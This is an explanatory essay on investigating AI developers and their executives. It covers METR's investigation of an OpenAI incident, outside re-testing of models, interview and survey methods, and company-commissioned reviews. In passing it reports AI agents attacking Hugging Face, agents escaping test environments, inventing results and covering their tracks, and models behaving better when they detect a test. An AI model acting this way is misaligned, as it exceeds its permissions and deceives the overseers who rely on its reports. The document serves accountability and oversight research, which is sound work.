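Critics of the METR and Redwood investigation object to calling it independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the records and could redact the results. It could also decline to invite the same people after the next incident. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of taking steps to limit independent accountability and asked whether it had restricted the team's access to any information. He called the work an "independent audit", though METR has previously said that it does not claim to have audited anything.

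The investigators acknowledged part of this criticism in their report. They wrote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They said this concern had affected their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stood by their conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and providing more data when asked.

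Their argument for accepting such terms is strong when the alternative is no outside investigation. Without their work, the public would have had much less reason to doubt that the agents were simply stealing answers. But the incentive they described is a serious problem when investigating executives, who could decide whether to let the investigators back. An employee who helps outsiders may also face risks, and OpenAI later dismissed METR's technical contact, for reasons the two sides dispute.

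Common Dreams reported that two experts, Arnold and Llerena, knew of nobody who had examined the incident without OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems, and work with outside experts such as METR. Such a body could have asked for the June incident tickets whether or not OpenAI considered them in scope.

Even METR's own proposals for voluntary investigations go well beyond what it received, as a comparison with the requirements that The Decoder summarised shows:

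| What METR says a thorough investigation needs | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | Records of a bit over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; the causes in training were out of scope |
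| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR also recommends experiments in which a developer removes part of the training data to see whether a model's behaviour changes. These would help explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but would not reveal whether a manager had ignored a warning about the agents. An investigator looking into that would need different evidence, primarily the tickets and messages.

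METR had already tried a broader approach in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their strongest internal models and shared a good deal of unpublished information. According to The Decoder, METR counted 44 cases of AI agents knowingly acting against their users' wishes, such as by escaping a test environment, inventing results or covering their tracks. METR called the report the first industry-wide assessment of such risks.

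METR covered four companies, so it could show that the problem was not confined to OpenAI, but it could not reconstruct each incident in the detail that three people later achieved for one attack. Its total of 44 is best understood as a minimum, since it depends on what the companies noticed and were willing to share. Bonta says that OpenAI alone has admitted more than 80 incidents. An investigator could ask which of these OpenAI had disclosed to METR, and why it left out any others that had happened by then.

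A company that has described its incidents to METR will find it harder to deny them later. This is one advantage that regular outside reviews have over investigations that start only after something has gone wrong. The auditors that developers promised to hire under the White House accord could build a similar record if their contracts let them keep copies of what they see.

### Measuring a product from outside

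An investigator can sometimes disprove a company's claim without seeing its records. Volkswagen had told American regulators and customers that its diesel cars met strict limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on ordinary roads.

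The engineers put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in a standard laboratory test, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the equipment was working and that a diesel car could comply.

These results, published in 2014, did not prove fraud. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulators retested the cars after the recall and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised laboratory tests and ran the emissions controls fully only during them.

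Prosecutors used company documents and employees' testimony to establish who had ordered the software and which executives knew about it, which the measurements could not show. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 to charges that included obstruction of justice, and two of its employees went to prison there. In 2018, US prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, who had been chief executive until September 2015. He has denied wrongdoing, and a German court halted his trial in 2024 because of his health.

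Outsiders can also check a claim about how a released AI model behaves by re-testing the model. In December 2024, OpenAI said its o3 model had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the research group Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested it and got about 10%.

Unlike the gap in Volkswagen's emissions results, this one had several plausible innocent explanations. OpenAI had quoted its figure for a setting that used a lot of computing power per problem, and Epoch's set of problems had changed since December. The released model was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested. Epoch's result was a useful warning to customers that they would not get the performance OpenAI had announced, but it was not evidence that anyone had lied.

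To expose a false claim, a tester therefore needs the same version of the model and the same settings, including any tools, instructions and safeguards. This is easiest with models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot change a copy the tester already has. An outsider with enough computing power could repeat OpenAI's retraining experiments on gpt-oss-120b without asking permission. If the model runs on the company's servers, the tester should record the exact version and repeat the test before the company replaces it.

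The tester also needs enough trials to rule out chance. Suppose a company claims its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and an outsider finds it complies with 25 out of 500. If the claim were true for those requests, we would expect about five failures, and the chance of 25 or more would be less than one in a billion. The company could still argue that the outsider had chosen unusually difficult requests. Testing the model on the company's own published requests might settle that argument, but running the outsider's requests on a competitor's model, as the engineers did with the BMW, would not.

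A company could also treat testers differently from customers, so testers should use ordinary paid accounts as well as any special access the company offers. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave better during the test. A bad result is therefore strong evidence against a safety claim, stronger than a good result would be in its favor.

Re-testing would have helped little in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI never released the main model, and the agents were working without the safeguards that its customers' models have. In later tests, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold, so a customer testing the public product might have seen nothing wrong.

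Re-testing also cannot reveal whether a company carried out the safety tests it described. If a developer skipped them but happened to release a safe model, the model would pass any safety test an outsider ran. An investigator would need the evaluation logs to catch the lie.

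## Questioning executives and staff

Investigators can learn from evaluation logs that nobody ran a safety test, but they usually have to interview people to find out why, and what the chief executive had heard about it before telling the board that the model had passed. An interview is also an innocent executive's best chance to explain a document that looks damning.

### Planning the interviews

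Investigators usually start with people who have little at stake and know how the records work, such as the engineer who maintains the evaluation logs. They then talk to witnesses who saw part of what happened, and question the accused executive last, when they know enough to notice an incomplete answer. But news of the earlier interviews spreads, so the executive may have heard most of the questions by then. Investigators can reduce this risk by interviewing the important witnesses on the same day, with a second round for whatever the first one missed, as OpenAI's directors could have done in 2023.

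Investigators should interview each witness with no one else present except the witness's own lawyer, because people who hear one another's accounts start to share mistakes as well as facts. A company lawyer who sits in on every interview can also tell later witnesses what earlier ones were asked.

The first questions should be open, such as "Tell me what he said about the review," because a question like "Did he tell you that legal had cleared it?" suggests the answer to the witness. An investigator questioning Murati about GPT-4 Turbo should therefore not mention the legal department or a particular lawyer until she does. Investigators should show a witness documents only after the witness has said what they remember unaided. Otherwise the witness may just summarize the document.

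Investigators normally withhold the source's name, what other witnesses have said and, at first, some of the evidence. They soon have to disclose the allegation itself, because an executive cannot answer "you misled the board" without knowing which statement and which meeting the investigator means.

An audio recording is the best record, though California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. Company lawyers often prefer to write a memo that mixes the witness's answers with their own impressions, partly because courts protect such memos more strongly from disclosure to opponents. A year later, it may be impossible to tell from the memo whether the executive said "I was told" or "I assumed". If there is no recording, a second interviewer can take near-verbatim notes, and the witness can correct and sign them within a day or two.

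### The Upjohn warning

Employees often assume that a friendly lawyer from their own company is there to help them. Before the first question, the lawyer should correct this with an Upjohn warning, which takes its name from *Upjohn Co. v. United States*. In that 1981 case, the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees, including junior ones, tell their company's lawyers. The privilege belongs to the company, so the warning makes these points:

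- The lawyer represents the company, or a committee of its board, and not the employee.
- The conversation is privileged, but only the company can decide whether to keep it secret.
- The company may pass on what the employee says to regulators or prosecutors without asking the employee.
- The employee should keep the conversation confidential, but remains free to report the underlying facts to the authorities.

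Lawyers have to be careful how they word instructions to keep interviews confidential. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 for having witnesses in internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement. The statement threatened them with discipline if they discussed the interviews without the legal department's permission. The SEC did not know of anyone the statement had silenced, but held that the wording could discourage whistleblowers.

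A missing or unclear warning can delay a case for months. In 2006 William Ruehle, chief financial officer of the chipmaker Broadcom, spoke to lawyers who were acting for the company and had also represented him personally. Broadcom later let the lawyers tell the government what he had said. A trial judge found that the lawyers had not properly warned Ruehle and barred prosecutors from using his statements. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2009, finding that Ruehle had not spoken in confidence because he knew the information would go to Broadcom's auditors.

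When a company's lawyers clearly warn employees that the company can hand over their answers, the employees may say less. A researcher might reasonably want her own lawyer before describing her part in a misleading safety report. Regulators and technical teams do not give this warning because they are not the company's lawyers, but they should still tell people whom they work for and who will see the answers.

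Witnesses are not under oath in these interviews, but lying in one can be a crime. Executives at the software company Computer Associates lied to the company's outside lawyers about its accounts, knowing the lawyers would repeat their answers to the government. Prosecutors treated this as obstruction of justice. Several executives pleaded guilty, including the former chief executive, Sanjay Kumar, who received a 12-year sentence in 2006 for securities fraud and obstruction.

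### What changes under oath

A witness who lies under oath in a US federal case risks up to five years in prison for perjury. Prosecutors must show that the statement was false and material, and that the witness knew it was false. Sworn testimony also produces an exact transcript, which lawyers can compare with anything the witness says later. In a deposition (sworn questioning before trial), the witness usually has to answer even when a lawyer objects, unless the answer is privileged. Federal civil rules normally limit a deposition to seven hours, so an investigator with 40 incidents to cover has to choose which ones to ask about.

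An answer that is literally true isn't perjury, even if the witness meant it to mislead. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified that he had no Swiss bank accounts. A lawyer asked, "Have you ever?" He replied that his company had had one for about six months. That was true, but he had also once held a personal account. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction in 1973, reasoning that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and repeated the question.

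An AI executive can evade a question with an answer that is true but misleading. Asked whether anyone warned him that the monitoring was inadequate, a careful executive might reply, "The team told me they were comfortable with the launch." The team may have said so in July, after warning him in May. The questioner then has to ask again whether anyone warned him at any time, in any form.

The answer "I don't recall" is hard to challenge because prosecutors can rarely prove that someone remembers. A questioner can ask what would refresh the executive's memory, who else would know, and whether he denies that the event happened or just can't remember it. An executive who has said under oath that he can't remember a meeting will find it awkward to give a detailed account of it at trial.

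In a federal lawsuit, a party can also require an opposing company to choose someone to testify on its behalf about listed subjects. That person has to prepare by finding out what the company knows. For example, if OpenAI had to provide a witness on its incident alerts, not having been involved with them would not be an acceptable reason for failing to answer.

If executives invoke their right against self-incrimination, a criminal jury is not allowed to hold it against them, but a civil jury generally is. An executive facing both kinds of case therefore has a hard choice about whether to answer questions.

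An oath does nothing for a witness's memory. Someone who sincerely misremembers a conversation from 2022 will misremember it under oath too.

### What demeanour reveals

US judges commonly tell jurors to consider how a witness behaves while testifying, and many investigators believe they can recognise a liar. Psychologists have tested this belief by filming people telling lies and truths and asking observers to say which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents reporting such experiments, covering 24,483 observers and 4,435 speakers. The observers were right about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

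Experience hardly helps people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo's data included 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors. In 20 direct comparisons, these professionals judged the same statements as other people and did no better. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) reached the same result from 108 studies with 16,537 participants, and also found that confidence was not significantly related to accuracy. An interviewer who feels certain that an executive is lying is therefore no more likely to be right than one who has doubts.

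Likelihood ratios, used earlier for witnesses, show that such a judgement is weak evidence. People call about 47% of lies deceptive, but also about 39% of true statements, so a judgement that someone is lying has a ratio of 47 to 39, or about 1.2. If the odds that an executive lied were 1 to 4 beforehand, they become 1.2 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 23%. A second interviewer in the room adds little, because both interviewers are reacting to the same behaviour.

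An accused executive's demeanor may be even less useful as evidence. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked more deceptive whether or not they were lying. In video without sound, observers believed 54% of the unmotivated speakers but 47% of the motivated ones. An honest chief executive who could lose the company may well look nervous. Chief executives also prepare for questioning, which probably makes any lies a little harder to spot.

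These experiments differ from real investigations in ways that could affect accuracy. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds and came from a stranger, while an investigator may question someone for hours. Judges who had seen the speaker before were slightly more accurate, at about 56% compared with 52%. But Bond and DePaulo found that accuracy was also within a few points of 50% in studies of serious lies and in studies of people who had known each other for a long time. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) likewise reports that accuracy varies little between settings or individuals.

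The bigger difference is that the judges had to decide on the spot and could not check anything. Bond and DePaulo note that when people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually say that the discovery took days, weeks or months and came from physical evidence or another person.

Researchers have since tried to detect lies more accurately by analysing what people say. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) reviews the main methods. The most widely used, Criterion-Based Content Analysis, scores a statement for features thought to be typical of real memories, such as unexpected complications. If users set the threshold to catch 95% of lies, they also label 75% of true statements as lies. If they limit false accusations to 1%, they catch fewer than 9% of lies.

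Software has done somewhat better than people at telling lies from true statements, with several programs about 70% accurate, but that is far too low for deciding whether a particular executive lied. Brennen and Magnussen describe an experiment in which a program classified 69% of statements correctly, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule it. They also cite a 2019 simulation by Timothy Luke, which found that a slight bias towards publishing positive results could account for all the apparent evidence that people can spot lies from behaviour.

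An investigator should infer almost nothing from an executive's demeanour. A long pause or a change of tone can be a reason to ask another question, but the investigator should not cite it as evidence in the findings.

### Holding back the evidence

Contradictions are much more useful to investigators than signs of nervousness, and interviewers are more likely to find them if they ask for a person's account before showing the evidence. Suppose an access log shows that an executive opened a report of a failed safety test at 9pm. The next morning, he told the board that the model had passed. If the interviewer begins by showing him the log, he has time to think of an explanation that fits it, such as having opened the file without reading it.

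The alternative is to leave the log until later:

1. The interviewer asks for a full account of how he prepared for the board meeting.
2. She asks what he had read about the tests and when, without mentioning the report.
3. She checks the innocent explanations while he has no reason to favour one of them. Does anyone else use his account? Does he ever open files to read later?
4. She shows him the log and asks him to explain any difference.

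An honest executive may well bring up the report himself at the second step, since he does not think he has anything to hide. A dishonest one has to guess what the interviewer knows, and if he says he had seen no results before the meeting, his answer contradicts the log.

The psychologists Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and their colleagues developed this approach, which they call the Strategic Use of Evidence. In a 2006 experiment, 82 police trainees each interviewed one mock suspect, who had either committed a staged theft or done something innocent that left similar evidence. Trainees who had learned the technique judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others. The technique helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. If half of the trainees had the training, the 95% confidence interval for the 29-point gap runs from about 11 to 48 points.

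Later studies mostly support the main result. Oleszkiewicz (2021), in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually than when they disclosed it at the start. Brennen and Magnussen list effect sizes for the technique of 1.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.43) from a 2014 meta-analysis and 1.72 (1.18 to 2.25) from the later one. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. But these analyses rest on few experiments, and Oleszkiewicz found signs that small studies with striking results had inflated some of the estimates.

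Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in interviews by video call. In *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*, 101 people played suspects who were guilty of theft and trying to appear innocent. Disclosing the evidence late again led suspects to contradict both the evidence and themselves more, and it did not damage rapport. But it did not get them to reveal anything new. An investigator who needs to learn what happened, as well as whether someone is lying about it, will need other witnesses.

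Everyone in that experiment played a guilty suspect, so it can't show how often the technique would make an innocent person look guilty. Brennen and Magnussen point out that innocent people also contradict the evidence, and they treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt. The risk is probably greater for executives than for the mock suspects, who were asked about something they had just done. A chief executive may be asked about one of 200 emails he received one day two years ago, and an honest "I never saw that" could easily be wrong.

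The evidence must also be sound. CREST's *Proximity based evidence disclosure enhancing evidence reliability* advises interviewers to assess the limits of their evidence before they disclose it, and warns that careless disclosure can lead someone to confess to a crime they did not commit. If an assistant had used the executive's account, or the log recorded a different time zone, the investigator would be wrong to conclude that the log contradicted the executive.

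Executives also have advantages that mock suspects lack. Their lawyers may refuse an interview without seeing the documents first, and in a lawsuit both sides normally have them. But the lawyers may not know which of several million documents the questioner considers important. An investigator who has to share documents beforehand can send a broad selection that includes the important one. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* warns against the opposite approach of confronting someone with too much evidence at the start of the interview, because this often produces unreliable statements and can help the person deceive the interviewer convincingly.

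### The language of executives

*Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) looked for signs of deception in executives' public statements, using 29,663 transcripts of US companies' calls about their quarterly results between 2003 and 2007. It labelled a call deceptive if the company later made a serious correction to the accounts for that quarter. Depending on how strictly "serious" was defined, between 1.6% and 13.6% of the chief executives' calls were labelled deceptive.

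They then trained statistical models on the kinds of words the executives used. In calls labelled deceptive, chief executives and chief financial officers referred more often to general knowledge ("you know") and less often to shareholder value. The chief executives also used more words like "fantastic" and fewer words expressing anxiety.

Given one deceptive call and one truthful call picked at random, the models would rate the deceptive one as more suspicious about 56–66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy could help a regulator choose which of 5,000 companies to look at first, but it is too low to decide whether one executive lied.

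Larcker and Zakolyukina assumed that the executives knew the accounts were wrong when they spoke, but acknowledged that they could not be certain. Some of the signs of deception also depended on what the executives' language was compared with. When they compared executives' language with that in their own earlier calls, references to general knowledge no longer predicted deception, but chief executives' avoidance of "I" did predict it.

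A newer study casts doubt on whether such models detect deception. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, matched 109 earnings calls that came before financial corrections with 218 calls from similar companies. Predictions based on the text of the calls scored 0.63 on a similar measure, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based on public facts about the companies, such as their size, losses and late filings, scored 0.65, and adding the text produced no detectable improvement. The sample was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

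Calls by the same companies two or three years earlier looked about as suspicious as the ones just before the corrections, so the model may have been recognising the kind of company that makes accounting errors. Efe and colleagues also tested a large language model, which scored slightly higher. With the names removed from the transcripts, it could identify the exact company in 66% of cases. It also scored nearly as well when given only the company's name and the date, so it may have been recalling the later corrections.

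*Lie to me* (2026) describes a model that rates how evasive executives sound when answering analysts. Its signal disappeared when the researchers swapped the audio between calls, which suggests that the model responds to how someone delivers a particular answer. But executives can have lawful reasons to be evasive, such as a lawyer's instruction not to discuss a pending case.

To build a similar model for AI executives' claims about safety, researchers would need many statements already known to be true or false. Courts and regulators have determined whether a statement was true in far too few cases. A lie-detection program would produce a score for a podcast interview with Altman or Amodei, but the score would be worthless as evidence.

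### Asking staff who are afraid to answer

Employees who fear retaliation may refuse an interview or say they saw nothing. An anonymous survey does not fully solve this, because they may doubt that it is anonymous. In a team of eight, a single "yes" to "Has a manager asked you to soften a safety result?" may let the manager guess who gave it.

A garbled survey protects staff by randomly changing a share p of "no" answers to "yes" before recording them, while leaving every "yes" unchanged. Anyone recorded as answering "yes" can then say the software changed their answer. A manager who has told everyone to answer "no" can't check whether they obeyed, since some of those who did will also be recorded as "yes".

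The investigator can still work out the overall rate. If a share t of staff really answer "yes", the share recorded as "yes" is t + p(1 − t). Solving for t gives:

t = (observed rate − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose 200 staff answer, p is 20%, and the software records 30% as "yes". The estimate is (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 12.5%. The 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so the true rate could be from about 5% to 20%.

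In this example, only 12.5 of every 30 recorded "yes" answers are real, so a manager who saw one particular "yes" and assumed that the person had complained would have a 42% chance of being right. Raising p to 50% would protect staff better by cutting that chance to about 22%, but it would also widen the margin of error to about 14 points.

The method fails for small groups. With 20 staff and the same percentages, the margin is about 25 points, so an estimate of 12.5% could mean that nobody has a complaint or that more than a third of the team does. These margins treat the staff as a sample from a larger group, but even if all 20 members of a safety team answered, the random switching alone would leave a margin of about 20 points. An investigator could use the method to survey everyone who works on model releases across a large developer, but should speak privately to the members of a small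 safety team.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested the method at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer whose senior managers wanted to know how common harassment was. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about their direct supervisors. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to nine groups that received different combinations of survey techniques, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*. Some workers answered direct questions, and others had their answers garbled.

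| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Implied rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | About 14% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | About 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | About 7% |

Boudreau and colleagues' figures imply that a company relying on direct questions would have missed nearly three-quarters of the reports of physical and sexual harassment. Garbling made less difference for threats, which workers were already more willing to report. The researchers could not check whether each report was true. Some workers may have used the protection to make false complaints, but it seems more likely that most of the increase came from workers who had been afraid to report real incidents.

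The researchers also tried having interviewers build rapport with workers and removing the record of each worker's team, but neither significantly increased reporting. They needed the team records to learn that most managers were involved and that victims were often the only ones in their teams. An investigator who waits for a second complaint from the same team before acting could therefore wait a long time.

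Engineers at an AI developer may respond differently from garment workers. They can find other jobs more easily, but they may have millions of dollars in shares to lose. Some will want to inspect the code before they believe that it garbles answers. An investigator could let them inspect it, and should keep the responses outside the company.

A garbled survey also can't establish that a particular executive lied. But if it shows that about one in eight staff say a manager has asked them to soften a safety result, the investigator knows the practice is worth pursuing and can demand drafts of safety reports without relying on any one employee.

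### When acting on a report exposes its source

Investigators can also expose a source by acting on what the source told them. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a game between an employee, a manager and an investigator. The employee may know that the manager is misbehaving and can tell the investigator, who cannot verify the report. The manager doesn't see the report but does see whether the investigator acts, and can threaten to punish the employee if that happens.

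If the investigator acts only on complaints, the manager can infer from any investigation that the employee talked. The manager can therefore threaten to punish the employee if an investigation begins, and reserve all punishment for that case. If the threat works, the employee stays silent, the investigator doesn't investigate, and the manager never has to carry out the threat. An outsider would see a company with no complaints and no retaliation.

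Investigators can make it harder for managers to tell whether someone complained by also reviewing some releases that nobody complained about. Suppose there is a complaint about one release in ten, and the investigator opens a review after 80% of complaints. If the investigator never opens a review without a complaint, every review reveals that someone complained. If the investigator also reviews 20% of the releases without complaints, then out of 100 releases there will be 8 reviews after complaints and 18 without them. A manager facing a review can then be only 31% sure that someone complained. Because a manager who retaliates would often be punishing someone who had said nothing, silence no longer keeps employees safe, and they have less reason to stay silent.

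In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, an earlier version of the paper, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) suggest first getting people to complain, then increasing enforcement without making each intervention reveal more about whether someone complained. In the example, the investigator could begin by reviewing 20% of releases with complaints and 5% of the others. Once complaints were coming in, the rates could rise to 80% and 20%. A review would reveal no more than before, because it would still be four times as likely after a complaint. They also show that an investigator can use changes in unverifiable reports to put bounds on the amount of misconduct, even when some people have reasons to report falsely.

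Strictly following this advice means ignoring some complaints at random, which would be indefensible if one of them said that executives were hiding a dangerous model. A regulator can get much of the benefit by acting on every serious complaint and adding random reviews. If it reviewed every release with a complaint and 20% of the rest, a reviewed release would have a 36% chance of having drawn a complaint. But the random reviews cost money and have to look the same as the others. They also do little to protect a complainant whose complaint contains a detail that only one person knew.

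In a related model, combining accusations can make witnesses' reports almost useless as evidence. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a court that adds up several accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one unspecified offence, when the punishment is severe. A potential offender then has a strong reason not to wrong two people. Someone with a true complaint should therefore expect to be the only one, to see the case fail and to face retaliation, and may decide not to report. Whether boards and executives behave this way is unknown, but the result is a reason to investigate each alleged lie separately before asking whether there is a pattern.

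Executives may also change what they do once reporting becomes easier. *Misconduct in Organizations* (Sarnoff and Sayed, 2025) shows that, under some conditions, easier reporting or better investigations can lead managers to harm employees in ways employees do not want to report. At an AI developer, an executive who used to tell staff to delete bad test results might instead arrange never to receive them. Complaints would fall, but the board would be no better informed. An investigator could look for this by picking releases at random and checking whether their safety test results reached anyone with the authority to stop the release.

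## Reviews that a company commissions of itself

When executives are accused of wrongdoing, their company often hires a law firm to investigate before any regulator has sent a subpoena. The board later announces the firm's findings, which may be the only ones the public has for years. These reviews can be quick and thorough, but the company largely decides what the investigators see and what outsiders learn.

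### How a company can shape the result

| Decision | How it can weaken the review | What an outsider can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and payment | The firm may hope for more work from the company | Who chose the firm, and what has the company paid it before? |
| Scope | Investigators answer a question nobody disputes | What did the engagement letter ask them to find out? |
| Access | The company picks the documents | Who ran the searches, and which requests did the company refuse? |
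| Witness confidentiality | Staff hold back because executives may learn what they said | Who can read the interview notes? |
| Privilege | The company quotes the conclusion and withholds the evidence | Will it waive privilege over the facts? |
| Form of report | A spoken briefing leaves nothing to check | Is there a written report, and who has read it? |
| Publication | The company releases only what suits it | Who wrote the summary, and did the investigators approve it? |

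Payment can influence experts who are trying to be fair. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, in some comparisons by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The experts used standard scoring systems, which leave less room for judgement than deciding whether a chief executive was candid.

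Readers can easily overlook a review's narrow scope because its finding can still be accurate. Super Micro Computer, which builds servers containing Nvidia's chips, announced in August 2026 that a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion of hardware to China. That finding does not cover managers who had already left. A criminal trial involving one of the company's co-founders is due in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*).

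Because of these flaws, an exoneration is weaker evidence than a finding of misconduct. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's own review clears 95% of executives who did nothing wrong and 60% of those who deceived their board. If an accused executive is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the review, an exoneration lowers the chance of guilt only from 50% to about 39%, while an adverse finding raises it to about 89%. The asymmetry holds whenever a company is reluctant to condemn its own leaders, but it can reverse if the directors already want the executive gone.

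### Why a self-review can still be worth having

A board can start a review within days and doesn't need a judge's permission to read the chief executive's email. OpenAI's review of Altman's removal took three months, while Musk's lawsuit against the company, which began in 2024, did not reach a verdict until May 2026.

The company can also order current employees to cooperate and discipline those who refuse. It can let its investigators see privileged legal advice, so a committee examining the GPT-4 Turbo dispute could have read any messages between Altman and OpenAI's lawyers. Large law firms have former prosecutors and document specialists, and can hire engineers to explain an evaluation log. Privilege may also encourage candour, since managers may describe mistakes more frankly, and lawyers write about them more bluntly, if neither expects a plaintiff to read the result.

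Some self-reviews find that executives misled their boards. After Wells Fargo, a US bank, admitted in 2016 that staff had opened accounts without customers' permission, its independent directors hired the law firm Shearman & Sterling and published a 110-page report the following April. The report described how Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, had resisted scrutiny and played down the problem. The directors had believed that 230 employees had been dismissed, and learned only from the 2016 settlements that the total was about 5,300. Tolstedt did not give the investigators an interview, and her lawyers rejected the conclusions. The board took back a further $75 million in pay from her and the former chief executive.

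In 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a government examination of the bank, and her plea supported a central part of the directors' account. But regulators had exposed the scandal before the directors commissioned the report, and both executives had left the bank months before it appeared. The directors were therefore in a very different position from a board investigating a chief executive it still wants to keep.

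### Delaware's tests of a committee's independence

Delaware judges have had to decide when to trust directors who investigate their colleagues. This comes up in derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or executives. The board can respond by appointing a special litigation committee, which investigates the claims and decides whether the company should pursue them. If the committee decides against it, it asks the court to dismiss the suit.

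The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981) that a company asking a court to dismiss a shareholder's suit on its committee's recommendation must prove that the committee's members were independent and acted in good faith, and that they had reasonable grounds for their conclusions after a reasonable investigation. Judges usually let the shareholder obtain some evidence on these points. Even if the company proves all of them, the judge can apply their own business judgement and let the suit continue.

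*In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003) shows how demanding the independence test can be. Shareholders accused Larry Ellison, then chief executive of the software company Oracle, and three other directors or executives of selling shares, or allowing sales, when they knew that results would disappoint. Oracle put two Stanford professors on its committee, both of whom had joined the board after the share sales. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses and wrote a report of more than 1,100 pages that recommended dismissing the case.

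Vice Chancellor Leo Strine refused to dismiss the suit because Oracle had not proved that its committee was independent. One of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the committee members. Another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had given it money and discussed giving more. Strine reasoned that friendship and loyalty to an institution can influence people who have nothing to gain financially, though he did not accuse the professors of dishonesty.

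The following year, after seeing the evidence, Strine ruled for the defendants, which was the outcome the committee had recommended even though it was not independent enough. A committee can fail the independence test and still be right, because the test is for deciding whether outsiders should rely on its conclusion without checking it.

*The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees* (Minor Myers, 2009) found from public companies' filings that these committees pursued or settled at least some of the claims in about 40% of cases. Lawyers' long-held assumption that the committees almost always protected the accused was therefore too cynical. But companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones, often at their insurers' expense, and nobody knows how many of the remaining 60% of cases deserved dismissal. The committees in the study also knew that a judge might question them.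 A board that investigates an executive without a derivative suit faces that scrutiny only if someone later sues.

No judge examined whether the committee that handled OpenAI's review was independent, because OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit with no shareholders to bring a derivative suit.

### WilmerHale's review of Altman's removal

The directors who took over OpenAI in November 2023 had agreed to bring Altman back before anyone investigated why the previous board had dismissed him. Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, interviewed "several leading law firms" and chose WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. The only other director was Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman.

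Taylor and Summers had not sat on the old board, so they had the clear advantage of not judging their own votes. But both became directors under the agreement that restored Altman, and a finding that he had lied to the previous board would have made that agreement look like a mistake. Altman also ran the company throughout the review, so current employees were answering questions about their own chief executive.

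OpenAI's special committee hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review "the events concerning" Altman's removal. Under that wording, investigators could describe the events fully without deciding whether Altman had told the directors anything false. *An OA update*, a forum post written as the review was ending, relayed a claim that the review's scope was narrow and that the investigators did not offer witnesses confidentiality, but the claim is second-hand and therefore weak evidence. OpenAI says the firm looked at management and governance issues raised with the old board, and at others it came across.

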